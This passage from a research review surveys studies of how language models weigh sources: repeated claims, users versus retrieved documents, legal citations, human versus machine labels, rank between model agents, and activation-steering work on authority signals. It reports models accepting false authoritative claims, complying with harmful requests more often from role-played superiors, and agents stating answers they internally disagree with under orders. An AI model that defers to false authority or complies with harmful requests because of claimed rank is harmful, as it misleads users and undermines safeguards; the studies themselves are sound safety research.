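Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect in people, who rate a statement as more accurate after seeing it before. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. The researchers got better results by training Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and combining this with a prompt about credibility. This reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when a government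 source faced a social media user.

### The user against a retrieved document

Many applications search a database and paste the results into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The user's message may then give one answer and a retrieved document another. Two groups of researchers have tested which one the model follows and reached opposite conclusions.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, took paragraphs from a reading test based on Wikipedia and made a second version of each, with the correct answer replaced by a false one. They had a language model reword one version so that the two weren't near copies, then put one in the user's question and the other in the retrieved text. All six models were more likely to answer wrongly when the false version was in the user's question, three times more likely in the most extreme case.

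Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models with shorter claims and calculated how much a correct claim from a user or a document multiplied the odds of a right answer. For GPT-4o-mini on everyday knowledge, a correct claim from the user multiplied the odds by about 12 and one from a document by about 18. The ratio of the first figure to the second is 0.66, and a ratio below 1 means the document had more influence. The ratio was below 1 in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. It averaged 0.895 and ranged from 0.43 to 1.55, so the preference for documents is common but usually modest.

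| | Li, Guo and colleagues | Li, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | ChatGPT-3.5, Gemma, Llama 2 in two sizes, Mistral and Vicuna | 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families |
| Questions | Reading comprehension | Everyday knowledge and school mathematics |
| What each source supplied | A full paragraph | A short claim built from a template |
| Where the user's claim appeared | Inside the user's question | Beside the document's claim, before the question |
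| Which source had more influence | The user | Usually the document |

The choice of measure doesn't explain the conflict. The 2025 experiment measured the harm from false claims, while the ratio above measures the benefit of true ones. But Li, Li and colleagues also measured resistance to false claims, and documents had more influence there too. Models kept a correct answer 41% of the time against a mistaken user and 31% against a mistaken document.

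The age of the models probably explains some of the difference. Li, Li and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns raw text predictors into assistants. Post-training lowered the average ratio from 1.19, a preference for the user, to 0.85 in the Llama family, and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3. Qwen3 models also favoured documents slightly more when they reasoned first. The researchers suggest that post-training may reward reliance on authoritative sources. The 2025 experiment mostly used models from an earlier generation, whose post-training may have had different effects.

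The two papers' results for Llama 3 8B, the one model they share, are closer than their main findings suggest. Li, Guo and colleagues report that it also favoured the user. In the 27-model experiment, the raw version favoured the user on both datasets, with ratios of 1.28 and 1.20. The post-trained version favoured the user on everyday knowledge (1.09) but the document on mathematics (0.65), so the kind of question can evidently reverse a model's preference.

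Wording matters at least as much. Li, Li and colleagues tested both bare answers and claims that GPT-4o had written to fit the question. The average ratio was about 0.85 with bare answers, but with the more natural GPT-4o claims it rose to 0.97 on everyday knowledge and 0.99 on mathematics, and the preference for documents almost vanished. The full paragraphs in the 2025 experiment were even more natural, so the words "user" and "document" may have had little effect there.

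That would explain a tie, but something else must have favoured the user. The most likely explanation is position. In the 2025 paper's illustration, the user's paragraph comes right before the question, and the retrieved text comes after both. In a reading test, the passage next to the question is normally the one the question is about. Li, Guo and colleagues report that changing the order of the paragraphs made little difference, but a paragraph can move and still be part of the user's question. In the 27-model experiment, both claims were in one message, and the researchers averaged over both orders.

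Li, Guo and colleagues attribute their result to undue trust in the user's authority as a human. Their design can't establish that, because it changed both who supplied the text and where it appeared, and the user claimed no authority. Schuster and colleagues tested the labels alone by crediting one table to "User" and the other to "AI Assistant". Their results don't fit a general preference for humans, because smaller models tended to choose the assistant's answer and larger ones the user's. The Gemma family was an exception, with every model choosing the user's answer.

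In the 2025 experiment, models relied on the source when the content didn't settle the question, which matches Seo and colleagues' finding that sources mattered most on hard questions. When asked which of two labelled paragraphs was more trustworthy, five models chose correctly only 49% to 59% of the time, close to chance. Given just the correct paragraph, they answered 88% to 94% of the questions correctly, so they could read the text but couldn't tell which version was false. When the false answer was absurd, such as "Saturday" for a means of transport, they noticed more easily and their preference for the user shrank.

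### Real authority that doesn't apply

The experiments so far treat a source as more or less reliable in general. Law complicates this, because a genuine statute can mislead if it has been repealed or belongs to another jurisdiction. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) therefore compared legal with medical questions in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*. They built a legal benchmark that records when each rule was valid and how rules relate to one another, then tested how models handled helpful and misleading references.

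Verified sources reliably helped models answer medical questions. On legal questions, models struggled to tell useful citations from misleading ones, stayed overconfident when the researchers altered the references, and reacted to superficial formatting. They also tended to accept a false but authoritative reference that contradicted what they already knew.

Larger models were more prone to this. Molfetta and colleagues link the problem to stronger instruction following, which can come with weaker resistance to misleading authority. A model that has learned to use the text in its prompt may rely on a bad citation as much as on a good one.

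In the 27-model experiment, capability seems to have had a different effect. The GPT-4o family relied most on its own knowledge, which accounted for 77% of the measured influence on its answers, compared with 38% for the Llama family. Bigger models aren't necessarily more sceptical, and the subject may explain why the results differ. A strong model can often answer an everyday question correctly, which gives it grounds to reject a false claim, but even when it can state a legal rule, it may not be able to tell whether that rule is still in force.

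*Sycophants in the Courtroom* asked models multiple-choice questions and gave them the references directly. This isolates how a model treats a citation, but a model working as a legal assistant would also have to find the citation, and it might have a search tool that could show the law had been repealed.

### Agreement on rank, disagreement on size

In these experiments, people and institutions of higher rank usually influence models more. The sizes of the effects can't be compared directly, because the physician who lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 35.6 points was the only source in the prompt, whereas each government agency's claim appeared with a conflicting one. A label's effect also depends on how much prior information the model has, and the models in the government experiment had none about the invented facts.

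False claims from ordinary sources also often mislead models. In the 27-model experiment, a false claim from either a user or a document overturned most correct answers, with a gap of about 10 points between the two. Removing the preference for documents would still leave a model too easily swayed by false claims.

A single instruction can matter as much as the identity of the source. When Li, Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only from its own knowledge, the share of correct answers it kept after seeing a false claim rose from 45% to 57%. It accepted corrections just as often. When they told it to rely only on the user, the share of correct answers it kept fell to 33%.

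A model's answers about whom it trusts poorly predict which sources will move it and how far. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models directly about the credibility of 15 pairs of source types. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model stated the same preference it had shown with the tables, but more strongly. In 38 cases, the stated preference significantly contradicted the model's behaviour.

Whether the claimed authority is the user or a third party may also matter. In Seo and colleagues' experiment, users who called themselves experts had almost no extra influence, whereas the physicians and government agencies in the experiments above were all third parties.

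## Is it being a machine or lacking expertise that lowers trust in a peer model?

Lacking expertise seems to lower trust more than being a machine does. Models usually give extra weight to a source that the prompt presents as an expert, whether it is a person or a machine. Calling a source a machine can raise or lower its weight, depending on the model and how the question is asked. This conclusion combines results from separate experiments, because none of those below tests human and machine experts and non-experts with the same measure.

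### Four kinds of source

Separating the effect of expertise from the effect of being human takes four sources.

| | Expert | No claim to expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A domain expert, a cardiologist | A friend, "a human" |
| Machine | A driving algorithm, for a driving task | "An LLM", "an algorithm" |

Let T be how far a model moves towards a source. The gap between an expert person and an ordinary machine is then the effect of expertise among people plus the effect of being a person among non-experts:

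T(expert person) − T(ordinary machine) = [T(expert person) − T(ordinary person)] + [T(ordinary person) − T(ordinary machine)]

Bajaj and Tiganj's results for Llama 3.3 70B provide three of the four values, measured in log-odds. Their nine experts moved the model 4.27 further than their nine LLMs did. Expertise adds 5.66 to that gap and being human subtracts 1.39, so in this case the expert label accounts for more than the whole difference.

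The missing value is Llama's trust in a machine labeled an expert. Llama might treat "expert" as meaningful only for people, in which case the label would add little trust in a machine. If the label raises trust in a machine as much as in a person, Llama should trust an expert machine at least as much as a human expert.

### Rating pilots, journalists and algorithms

Bo, Mok and Anderson tested something close to an expert machine in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a person and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music. They identified the person by a relevant job, such as pilot or journalist, called the machine "an algorithm", and gave no information about how well either performed.

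All eight models rated the people higher on average, by between 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 31 points (the smaller of two Llama 3 models). Five of the eight significantly preferred the person on every task.

Calling someone a journalist implies expertise in writing news articles, while "an algorithm" could be any program. So Bo and colleagues repeated the ratings with two other descriptions of the machine. Trust rose when they gave the algorithm a matching speciality, such as autonomous driving for the task of driving a car, and fell when they called it an "LLM agent". The models still rated the human experts significantly higher in both versions.

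Expertise therefore explains part of the gap in these ratings. The rest could be a penalty for being a machine or a further judgement about skill. The tasks included piloting a plane and driving a truck, and a language model in 2024 would have been a poor choice for either. When a model rates an "LLM agent" below a purpose-built algorithm, the rating may also reflect a judgement about skill.

### Betting on a cardiologist or an algorithm

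The same models behaved very differently when they had evidence of each source's accuracy. For six of the tasks, Bo and colleagues showed them ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and told them to bet $100 on one of the two for the next case. One source was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The human and the algorithm were each the better source in half the trials, so a model that always bet on the better one would choose the human half the time.

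The models favoured the algorithm on all six tasks. They bet on it 70% of the time in the task of predicting students' performance. Their preference was weakest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials and the cardiologist in 35%, and made no choice in the rest. When the researchers called both predictors algorithms in two of the tasks, the models as a group showed no consistent preference, so the labels probably caused the preference for the algorithm.

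Bo and colleagues fitted one regression to these bets and another to those from a January 2026 rerun. Converting the coefficients into probabilities gives a rough estimate of how often a model bet on the better predictor in a typical task.

| Models | When the human expert was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, mid-2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, mid-2024 | 68% | 97% |
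| Smaller, January 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, January 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

In 2024, the smaller models did worse than chance when the human was the better predictor. A prior belief in algorithms is a weak explanation for this. If a model starts out treating every level of accuracy as equally likely for both sources, then sees one get nine out of ten predictions right and the other get five, it should be about 97% sure that the first is more accurate. Only a very strong prior belief in algorithms would justify betting against the human after such a record, and the same models had just rated human experts as more trustworthy.

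Perhaps the models see a list of yes/no predictions with outcomes as a statistics problem and associate statistics with algorithms. The ratings predicted the bets poorly. On the six tasks in both experiments, the typical model preferred the human about 2.6 times as often when rating as when betting.

### What changed by January 2026

The rerun used GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama 4 models. The table shows that these models read the record much better than the earlier ones. Bo and colleagues found that the bets still leaned towards the algorithm, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

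The ratings no longer showed an overall preference for human experts. Five of the six models showed no significant gap on average, and GPT-5 favoured algorithms. All six gave the algorithm the higher score more often than chance would predict. These results could both hold if the algorithm scored slightly higher on many tasks and much lower on a few, and the newer models did still tend to prefer human experts for subjective tasks.

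The rerun again compared human experts with "an algorithm", so if the models had a fixed preference for expertise, they should still have trusted the people more. The newer models may assume that an algorithm offered for a job was built for that job. Bo and colleagues suggest that better reasoning and increasingly favourable writing about AI in the training data may both have contributed to the change.

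Newer models may still favour experts. Bajaj and Tiganj found a strong pull towards experts in models mostly released in 2025, but they measured changes in answers and named the machine as an LLM. Bo and colleagues found that the label "LLM agent" lowers trust in the 2024 models, but it is unclear whether it still does in newer ones.

### Ordinary people and ordinary machines

If being a machine lowers trust by itself, models should also prefer an ordinary person to a machine. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, found that GPT-4 slightly preferred the machine. They gave GPT-4 pairs of numerical forecasts and asked it to produce a final one. The prompt attributed each forecast to a human, a machine-learning model or an unspecified source, and included both sources' errors from the previous round. The researchers then calculated the weight GPT-4 gave each source, from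 0 to 100, by how close the final forecast was to that source's forecast.

Compared with no label, the human label lowered a source's weight by 1.5 points when both sources had made large errors and by 1.2 points when both had made small errors. The machine-learning label made no reliable difference in either case.

These effects are small, although the averages may understate them. The two weights in a pair always add up to 100, so when both forecasters are human, their weights average 50 regardless of how much GPT-4 trusts humans. Including these pairs dilutes any preference GPT-4 shows when a human is paired with a machine.

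Feng and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 penalizes human errors more than machine errors, but their regression doesn't support this. Compared with an unnamed source, the penalty per unit of error was 0.063 points larger for a human and 0.075 points larger for a machine-learning model, which is practically the same. The results look more like a small, constant advantage for the machine. They recommend the label "human expert" to restore the balance, but don't report testing it.

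Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, compared human and AI identities in conversations between two copies of a model. The copies answered a question, read each other's responses and answered again. One copy took on the identity of a person, such as a Black physician, or of that person's AI assistant. The other copy only sometimes learned this identity. The researchers measured how often this copy switched to its partner's answer after a disagreement.

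They tested eight models and six demographic labels on three sets of questions. Only one combination of model and label gave a significant difference between person and assistant on all three sets: Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, was less receptive to an older person than to an older person's AI assistant.

Requiring the same result on three sets of questions could miss weaker effects. An assistant that represents a physician may also gain some of the physician's authority, unlike a source that the prompt calls only "another LLM". Still, a strong and general distrust of machines should have appeared in more than one combination. It should also have made friends more persuasive than LLMs in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment, but it didn't. The main evidence for such distrust is Seo and colleagues' finding that a right answer from a friend helped more than one from ChatGPT.

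### Credentials and rank between two models

Expertise often comes with rank. In the master's thesis *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) found that an explicit statement of rank led to more deference than credentials did. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, each rated how positive a film review was on a scale from 0 to 1, then saw each other's ratings and could revise their own. Barkett counted a revision of more than 0.01 towards the partner's rating as deference.

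In a pilot, the prompts described the credentials and expertise of the two copies of the model, much as studies of people do. How often the copies deferred differed by only 6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Barkett then made one copy a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and stated whose judgement took precedence. Over about 500 trials, the junior copy deferred 59% of the time and the senior copy 24%, a gap of 35 points. When the prompts gave both copies equal standing, the gap was under 2 points.

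The new wording told the models what to do as well as who they were, so the junior copy may have followed an instruction without treating the senior as more accurate. Barkett similarly argues that models respond to procedural instructions more than to social signals. Since the senior copy was also an "expert", the experiment can't show what effect rank would have without expertise. One inconclusive pilot also doesn't show that credentials have no effect.

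Barkett also paired GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model.

| Status in the prompt | GPT-4.1 nano deferred | GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano senior, GPT-3.5 Turbo junior | 37% | 78% |
| Equal | 76% | 78% |
| Not mentioned | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 nano junior, GPT-3.5 Turbo senior | 77% | 74% |

Barkett concludes that differences in capability override differences in status, because making the weaker model senior didn't reverse the hierarchy. On this view, the models have some implicit sense of which is more capable. But when their status was equal, GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred at almost the same rate as GPT-4.1 nano. It should have deferred more if it recognised that its partner was stronger. The models also saw little of each other's work beyond a rating between 0 and 1, which is a poor clue to ability.

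A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly ignored status, while GPT-4.1 nano kept its own rating more often when the prompt gave it the senior role. Deference was probably higher in these mixed pairs because different models disagree more often than two copies of one model, and Barkett's measure counts a trial as no deference when both ratings are the same. If this explanation is right, the models were responding to how their partner was described, not to its actual ability.

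### Models cast as superiors and subordinates

Rank also made a difference when both speakers were models playing human roles. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested six models in 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. In one test, a speaker tried to change the other's mind, and in another it made a request that a model should refuse. GPT-5 judged from the transcripts whether each attempt succeeded.

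| Model | Persuasion by subordinate | Persuasion by superior | Harmful request from subordinate | Harmful request from superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

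Superiors succeeded more often in every row. In the three larger models, at the bottom of the table, higher rank increased persuasion success by a tenth to a fifth and compliance with harmful requests by a third to three-fifths. Rank may therefore matter more for what these models do than for what they accept as true, which would fit Barkett's results.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's verdicts only 80% to 83% of the time, and most of the gaps are a few points. The paper also reports some figures inconsistently. For harmful requests from a superior to Qwen 2.5 7B, one table gives 11.5% and another gives 7.3%.

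It is also unclear whether a model playing a subordinate has been convinced when it gives in. A model playing a teacher may agree with the principal because agreeing fits the role, and Vijjini and colleagues treat some effects of status as signs of realistic role-play.

They also told the models to show none of these effects. GPT-5's compliance with harmful requests fell to 0.2% for subordinates and 0.3% for superiors, and persuasion fell below 2% for both. GPT-5 became harder for anyone to influence, so this doesn't show that it learned to ignore rank in particular.

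### The label and the text

A peer model's text can also influence the reader without any label. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) tested an agent that makes the final decision after hearing from other agents. The agent's accuracy fell as its peers became more capable and as their arguments became longer. More capable peers may argue better, and so be persuasive without a label.

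A model could therefore find AI-written prose convincing, perhaps because it resembles its own, and still discount a message labelled as AI. An experiment that compares a human-written message labelled as human with a model-written message labelled as AI would measure only the combined effect of the writing and the label. The two effects might even cancel, making the model appear to have no preference.

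To isolate the effect of the label, Tang and colleagues use the same model to write every message and compare conversations that reveal the partner's identity with conversations that hide it. The writing affects both kinds of conversation, so subtracting one result from the other should remove most of its influence.

To measure the effect of the writing as well, researchers could collect messages from people and models that make the same argument, then show each one with no label, the correct label and the wrong label. The unlabeled messages would test whether the tested model prefers AI-written text, and the mislabeled ones would test whether that preference survives when it believes a person wrote the AI's message. Adding "expert" to half of the labels would let researchers compare people and machines both with and without claimed expertise.

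## What happens inside a model when a claim is credited to an authority?

When a prompt says that someone endorses an answer, a model's internal numbers shift measurably, and part of the shift depends on who the endorser is. Researchers have made several models much less likely to follow a wrong "verified source" by deleting that shift, without changing the prompt. Their results suggest that deferring to a source and agreeing with a user are partly separate processes. No study appears to have run the same test on claims credited to another AI.

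### A verified source against a self-declared expert

Kumar and Chopra gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers and asked for a one-sentence reply. They recorded each model's answer to the question alone, then its answer when a "verified source" note endorsed the wrong option. In a separate comparison, a user who claimed expertise endorsed the wrong option instead.

| Model | Right with no note | Flip rate with the verified source | User's effect as a share of the source's |
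|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 91% | 87.5% | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 47% | 82.9% | 75% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82% | 82.8% | About equal |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77% | 65.4% | 26% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90% | 62.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75% | 44.9% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 44.7% | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97% | 0.6% | Neither had an effect |

The note overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models. The source raised the rate of wrong answers more than the user did in six of those seven, though only slightly in Qwen3.5. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and neither affected Gemini. Knowing the answers can't fully explain Gemini's resistance, because Grok and GPT-5.4 also got more than 90% right on their own and still switched to wrong answers.

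OLMo-3.1's flip rate is less concerning than it would be if the model had reliably known the answers. It scored 47% on questions where guessing between two options would give 50%, so many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which are reasonable to abandon.

Crediting the answer to an authority mattered more than just mentioning it. Gemma-4 was wrong 10% of the time with no note and about 21% of the time with "It is strongly suggested that the answer is X", which credits nobody. When the note credited a verified source, it was wrong 67% of the time. In all five models with public weights, a hedged note had the least effect and the verified source had the most.

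### Deleting a direction

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Kumar and Chopra averaged the activations over many prompts that included the source's note, then subtracted the average for the same questions without it. The difference is an activation direction, which describes how the note typically shifts the model's state. They computed another direction for the user's claim in the same way.

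They then removed each direction while the model was running. If h is the list of activations and v is the direction scaled to length one, the new activations are

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

The product h·v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It measures how far h extends along v. Setting α to 1 removes all of h's component along v, and setting it to 0.5 removes half.

Suppose a model's internal state had only two numbers. The first rises when anyone endorses an answer, and the second rises if the endorser is a source and falls if it is the user. Starting from (0, 0), a source's note moves the state to (9.8, 2.0), and a user's claim moves it to (9.8, −2.0). Scaled to length one, these directions are (0.98, 0.20) and (0.98, −0.20). Their cosine is 0.98 × 0.98 − 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.92, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular.

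Removing the user direction from the state that follows the source's note, (9.8, 2.0), leaves (0.8, 3.8). The product h·v is 9.8 × 0.98 − 2.0 × 0.20 = 9.2, so the formula subtracts 9.2 × (0.98, −0.20), or about (9.0, −1.8).

| State | After removing the source direction | After removing the user direction |
|---|---|---|
| Source's note: (9.8, 2.0) | (0, 0) | (0.8, 3.8) |
| User's claim: (9.8, −2.0) | (0.8, −3.8) | (0, 0) |

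Each removal cancels its own shift completely and most of the other shift. What remains of the other shift is mainly the number that identifies the speaker.

### Nearly parallel directions with different effects

The real directions are about as close as those in the example, with a cosine of 0.91 in Qwen3.5, 0.995 in GPT-OSS and 0.90 in OLMo-3.1. Removing them still had very different effects on how often the models followed the wrong answer.

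| Model | Direction removed | Change when a source endorsed it (points) | Change when a user endorsed it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

If a source's note shifts the model's state exactly along the source direction, removing the user direction leaves √(1 − c²) of the shift's length, where c is the cosine between the two directions. This leaves 41% of the length in Qwen3.5, 43% in OLMo-3.1 and 10% in GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS still followed the wrong source almost as often as it did before the removal, so deference doesn't seem to require most of the shift.

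Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions are mostly a shared signal that someone has endorsed an answer, and that the small part that differs carries the effects specific to each speaker. They present this as an interpretation because they didn't remove the shared part by itself.

The results of these removals also fit a simpler explanation, in which a model follows a note whenever any trace of the shift remains, whatever that trace represents. Removing the matching direction would leave no trace on average, but removing the other direction would leave some. The pattern in the table could then appear even if nothing in the model's state represented who the speaker was.

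The separation is also incomplete. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. As a control, the researchers also removed the assistant direction, which is the difference between a model's activations when it responds in its usual assistant role and when it plays other characters. This barely changed the three models in the table, but in OLMo-2 it reduced agreement with the wrong source by 70 points, as much as removing the source direction did. The researchers therefore excluded OLMo-2 from their causal claim.

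A standard direction for reducing sycophancy lowered agreement with wrong sources by only 3 to 17 points. This is weak evidence that sycophancy and deference to sources differ, because the direction barely reduced sycophancy itself, lowering agreement with wrong users by less than 3 points.

### Changing the speaker without changing the text

A second intervention, the attribution patch, tests the role of the speaker more directly. Kumar and Chopra measured the average shift from a source's claim, s, and from a user's claim, u. They took the difference, s − u, and removed any overlap with the average of the two shifts, (s + u)/2. In the two-number example, s − u is (0, 4.0) and the average is (9.8, 0), so there is no overlap and the patch changes only the second number.

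The two prompts were almost identical. One introduced the speaker as "a verified expert source" and the other as "the user", and both then quoted the same sentence endorsing the wrong answer. While the model read this passage, the researchers added the patch in one direction to make the speaker look more like a user, and in the opposite direction to make the speaker look more like an expert. They counted the model as following the wrong answer if it gave that answer the higher probability.

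| Model | Gap between source and user (points) | Source pushed towards user | User pushed towards source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 20.1 | −11.0 | +11.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 50.0 | −30.5 | +32.0 |
| OLMo-3.1 | 34.0 | −19.4 | +20.3 |

The patch closed 55% to 61% of the gap on 512 questions that the researchers had not used to construct it. A surviving trace can't explain this result, because the patch leaves the shared signal in place and reversing the patch's sign reverses its effect. But a verified expert and a user differ in credibility as well as identity, and the researchers acknowledge that the patch may change more than who seems to be speaking.

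In the same experiment, more than half of the gap came from the phrasing. When the source's note used ordinary wording and the user said "I am pretty sure", the gaps in the three models were 34.8, 86.5 and 58.8 points. When separate fields gave the speaker and an identical claim, the gaps fell to 15.6, 38.9 and 26.5 points, or 45% of their original size in all three models. Such close agreement is surprising when the original gaps differed so much, which makes independent replication especially useful.

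### Adding and removing authority

Kumar and Chopra also fitted a general authority direction from notes that endorsed right and wrong answers. Adding it to prompts without a note flipped 59% of OLMo-3.1's correct answers, 33% of GPT-OSS's, 19% of OLMo-2's and 16% of Qwen3.5's. Random directions had almost no effect. But each question listed only one wrong option, so the direction may have made the models rely less on their own knowledge without making them trust anyone.

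Removing the direction reduced agreement with wrong sources in four of the five models. Removing it also reduced this agreement on questions about everyday physical tasks, although the researchers had fitted the direction on trivia.

| Model | Followed the wrong source on trivia, before and after | On everyday physical tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 42.7% → 5.2% | 57.3% → 4.5% |
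| GPT-OSS | 59.9% → 44.0% | 87.6% → 73.0% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 83.4% → 64.0% | 96.2% → 78.0% |
| OLMo-2 | 82.8% → 53.3% | 89.0% → 66.5% |
| Gemma-4 | 58.7% → 55.8% | 97.7% → 97.1% |

Some of these recoveries are doubtful. In one, OLMo-3.1 still gave 1959 as Barack Obama's birth year, then added an answer marker followed by 1961, and the scoring program counted the second date.

The experiment didn't test whether the models could still learn from a source that was right. They might have lost that ability, since the direction came partly from correct endorsements. Tests of general knowledge and school mathematics found no loss of accuracy, but they were small enough to miss a drop of 6 to 14 points.

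Adding the authority direction also made some models give in to users who kept repeating a false assumption. GPT-OSS gave in after first resisting in 91% of conversations, up from 39%, and Qwen3.5 did so in 63%, up from 45%. This fits a shared endorsement signal, but the increase may also reflect damage to the models' writing. In one published example, GPT-OSS fell into repetitive loops, which the grader counted as failing to correct the user.

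### Where the right answer fades

Joswin and colleagues tracked the answer through the layers of three small models in their study of medical ranks. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, a hint that a physician favoured a wrong option cut accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B.

To see when this happened, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies a model's final decoding step to an earlier layer to estimate roughly what the model would answer if processing stopped there. The physician's wrong answer overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. The researchers call these late layers, but Llama has 32 layers, so its change began about halfway through. On the same questions, hints from lower-ranked people didn't make the wrong answer overtake the correct one.

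Joswin and colleagues also used runs without a hint to train probes, small classifiers that predict the correct option from a model's activations. On questions where the physician had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%. The fall was smaller for lower ranks. They conclude that the models erase the correct answer.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so a probe that scores 5% must be detecting something other than the correct answer, most likely the option the model is about to choose. On questions the model answers correctly on its own, the correct option and the chosen option are the same, so a probe trained on those questions could easily learn to detect the chosen option instead.

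*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) reports a similar problem. A coordinator told an agent which answer letter to report regardless of its own view, and Ni and Zou then tried to read the agent's own letter from its activations. Their method did not rank that letter first in any of 1,000 cases, although the agent's preferred and reported answers were known to differ. Their method and models were different, but their result shows that an answer can be unreadable at that point without being lost.

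An example from Joswin and colleagues supports this. Gemma-2-9B worked out the correct urine values for a patient with untreated diabetes both with and without the physician's hint, but with the hint it then chose an option that contradicted those values. The model still had the medical knowledge but did not use it to choose its answer.

To avoid this difficulty, Ni and Zou looked for a fact that a model needs for the right answer but that nobody states. For example, a model has to identify Spain to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The researchers used scripted AI peers that insisted on a wrong answer, such as Rome, and then looked for the unstated fact in the activations of agents that gave in. In three of four models, this fact ranked among the 100 most likely words more often than an unrelated control did, by 85, 22 and 24 percentage points. In Llama the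 difference was only 3 points, but it rose to 25 when they hid the agent's earlier answer.

In the two Qwen models, strengthening the missing fact restored the original answer in 41% and 19% of cases at the most effective setting, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated fact. The same intervention had no effect in Gemma and Llama, so a fact can be present without being easy to use.

An order may also leave a different internal trace than a persuasive claim does. When a coordinator required agents to state a wrong answer regardless of what they believed, the missing fact was much harder to find, with a difference of 25 points in the smaller Qwen model and no more than 4 in the others. A model following an order can give the required answer without working out its own, so Ni and Zou don't treat a weak trace as evidence that the model's belief has changed.

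### Why one averaged direction worked and another failed

Joswin and colleagues also tried to reproduce the physician's influence without the hint. For each question, they subtracted the activations without the hint from those with it, then added the difference to a run without the hint. This flipped 63% to 82% of the answers that the physician had changed. Adding the average difference across all questions flipped 7% or less, no more than adding a random vector did. They conclude that models have no general signal for trusting a source more, which seems to conflict with the trivia results.

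| | Trivia experiment | Medical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, with 20 to 32 billion parameters | Three, with 8 to 9 billion parameters |
| Wrong options per question | One | Three |
| Layer where researchers added the direction | 2 in Qwen3.5, 15 in OLMo-3.1, 16 in GPT-OSS and OLMo-2 | 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma, 29 in Qwen3 |
| Correct answers flipped by the averaged direction | 16% to 59% in four models | 7% or less |

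The number of answer options probably explains part of the difference. The vector from one question encodes which option the physician named as well as any increase in trust. Averaging the vectors over hints for A, B, C and D mostly cancels out the named option. What remains is trust in a hint, and the new prompt doesn't contain one. The trivia questions had two options, so a model that doubted its answer had only one other to switch to.

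The options can't explain everything, however. Joswin and colleagues also averaged the difference between a physician's hint and a first-year student's, and added that average to prompts containing a hint from someone of lower rank. Adding it had a negligible effect, even though the model now had a hint to trust.

The choice of layer may explain the rest. The medical experiment added its vectors at the layer where the wrong answer takes over, which may be too late for a general signal about the source to have an effect. In the trivia experiment, the most effective layers were much earlier in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, which have 64 layers each, but not in GPT-OSS, which has 24. Repeating the medical experiment at earlier layers would test this.

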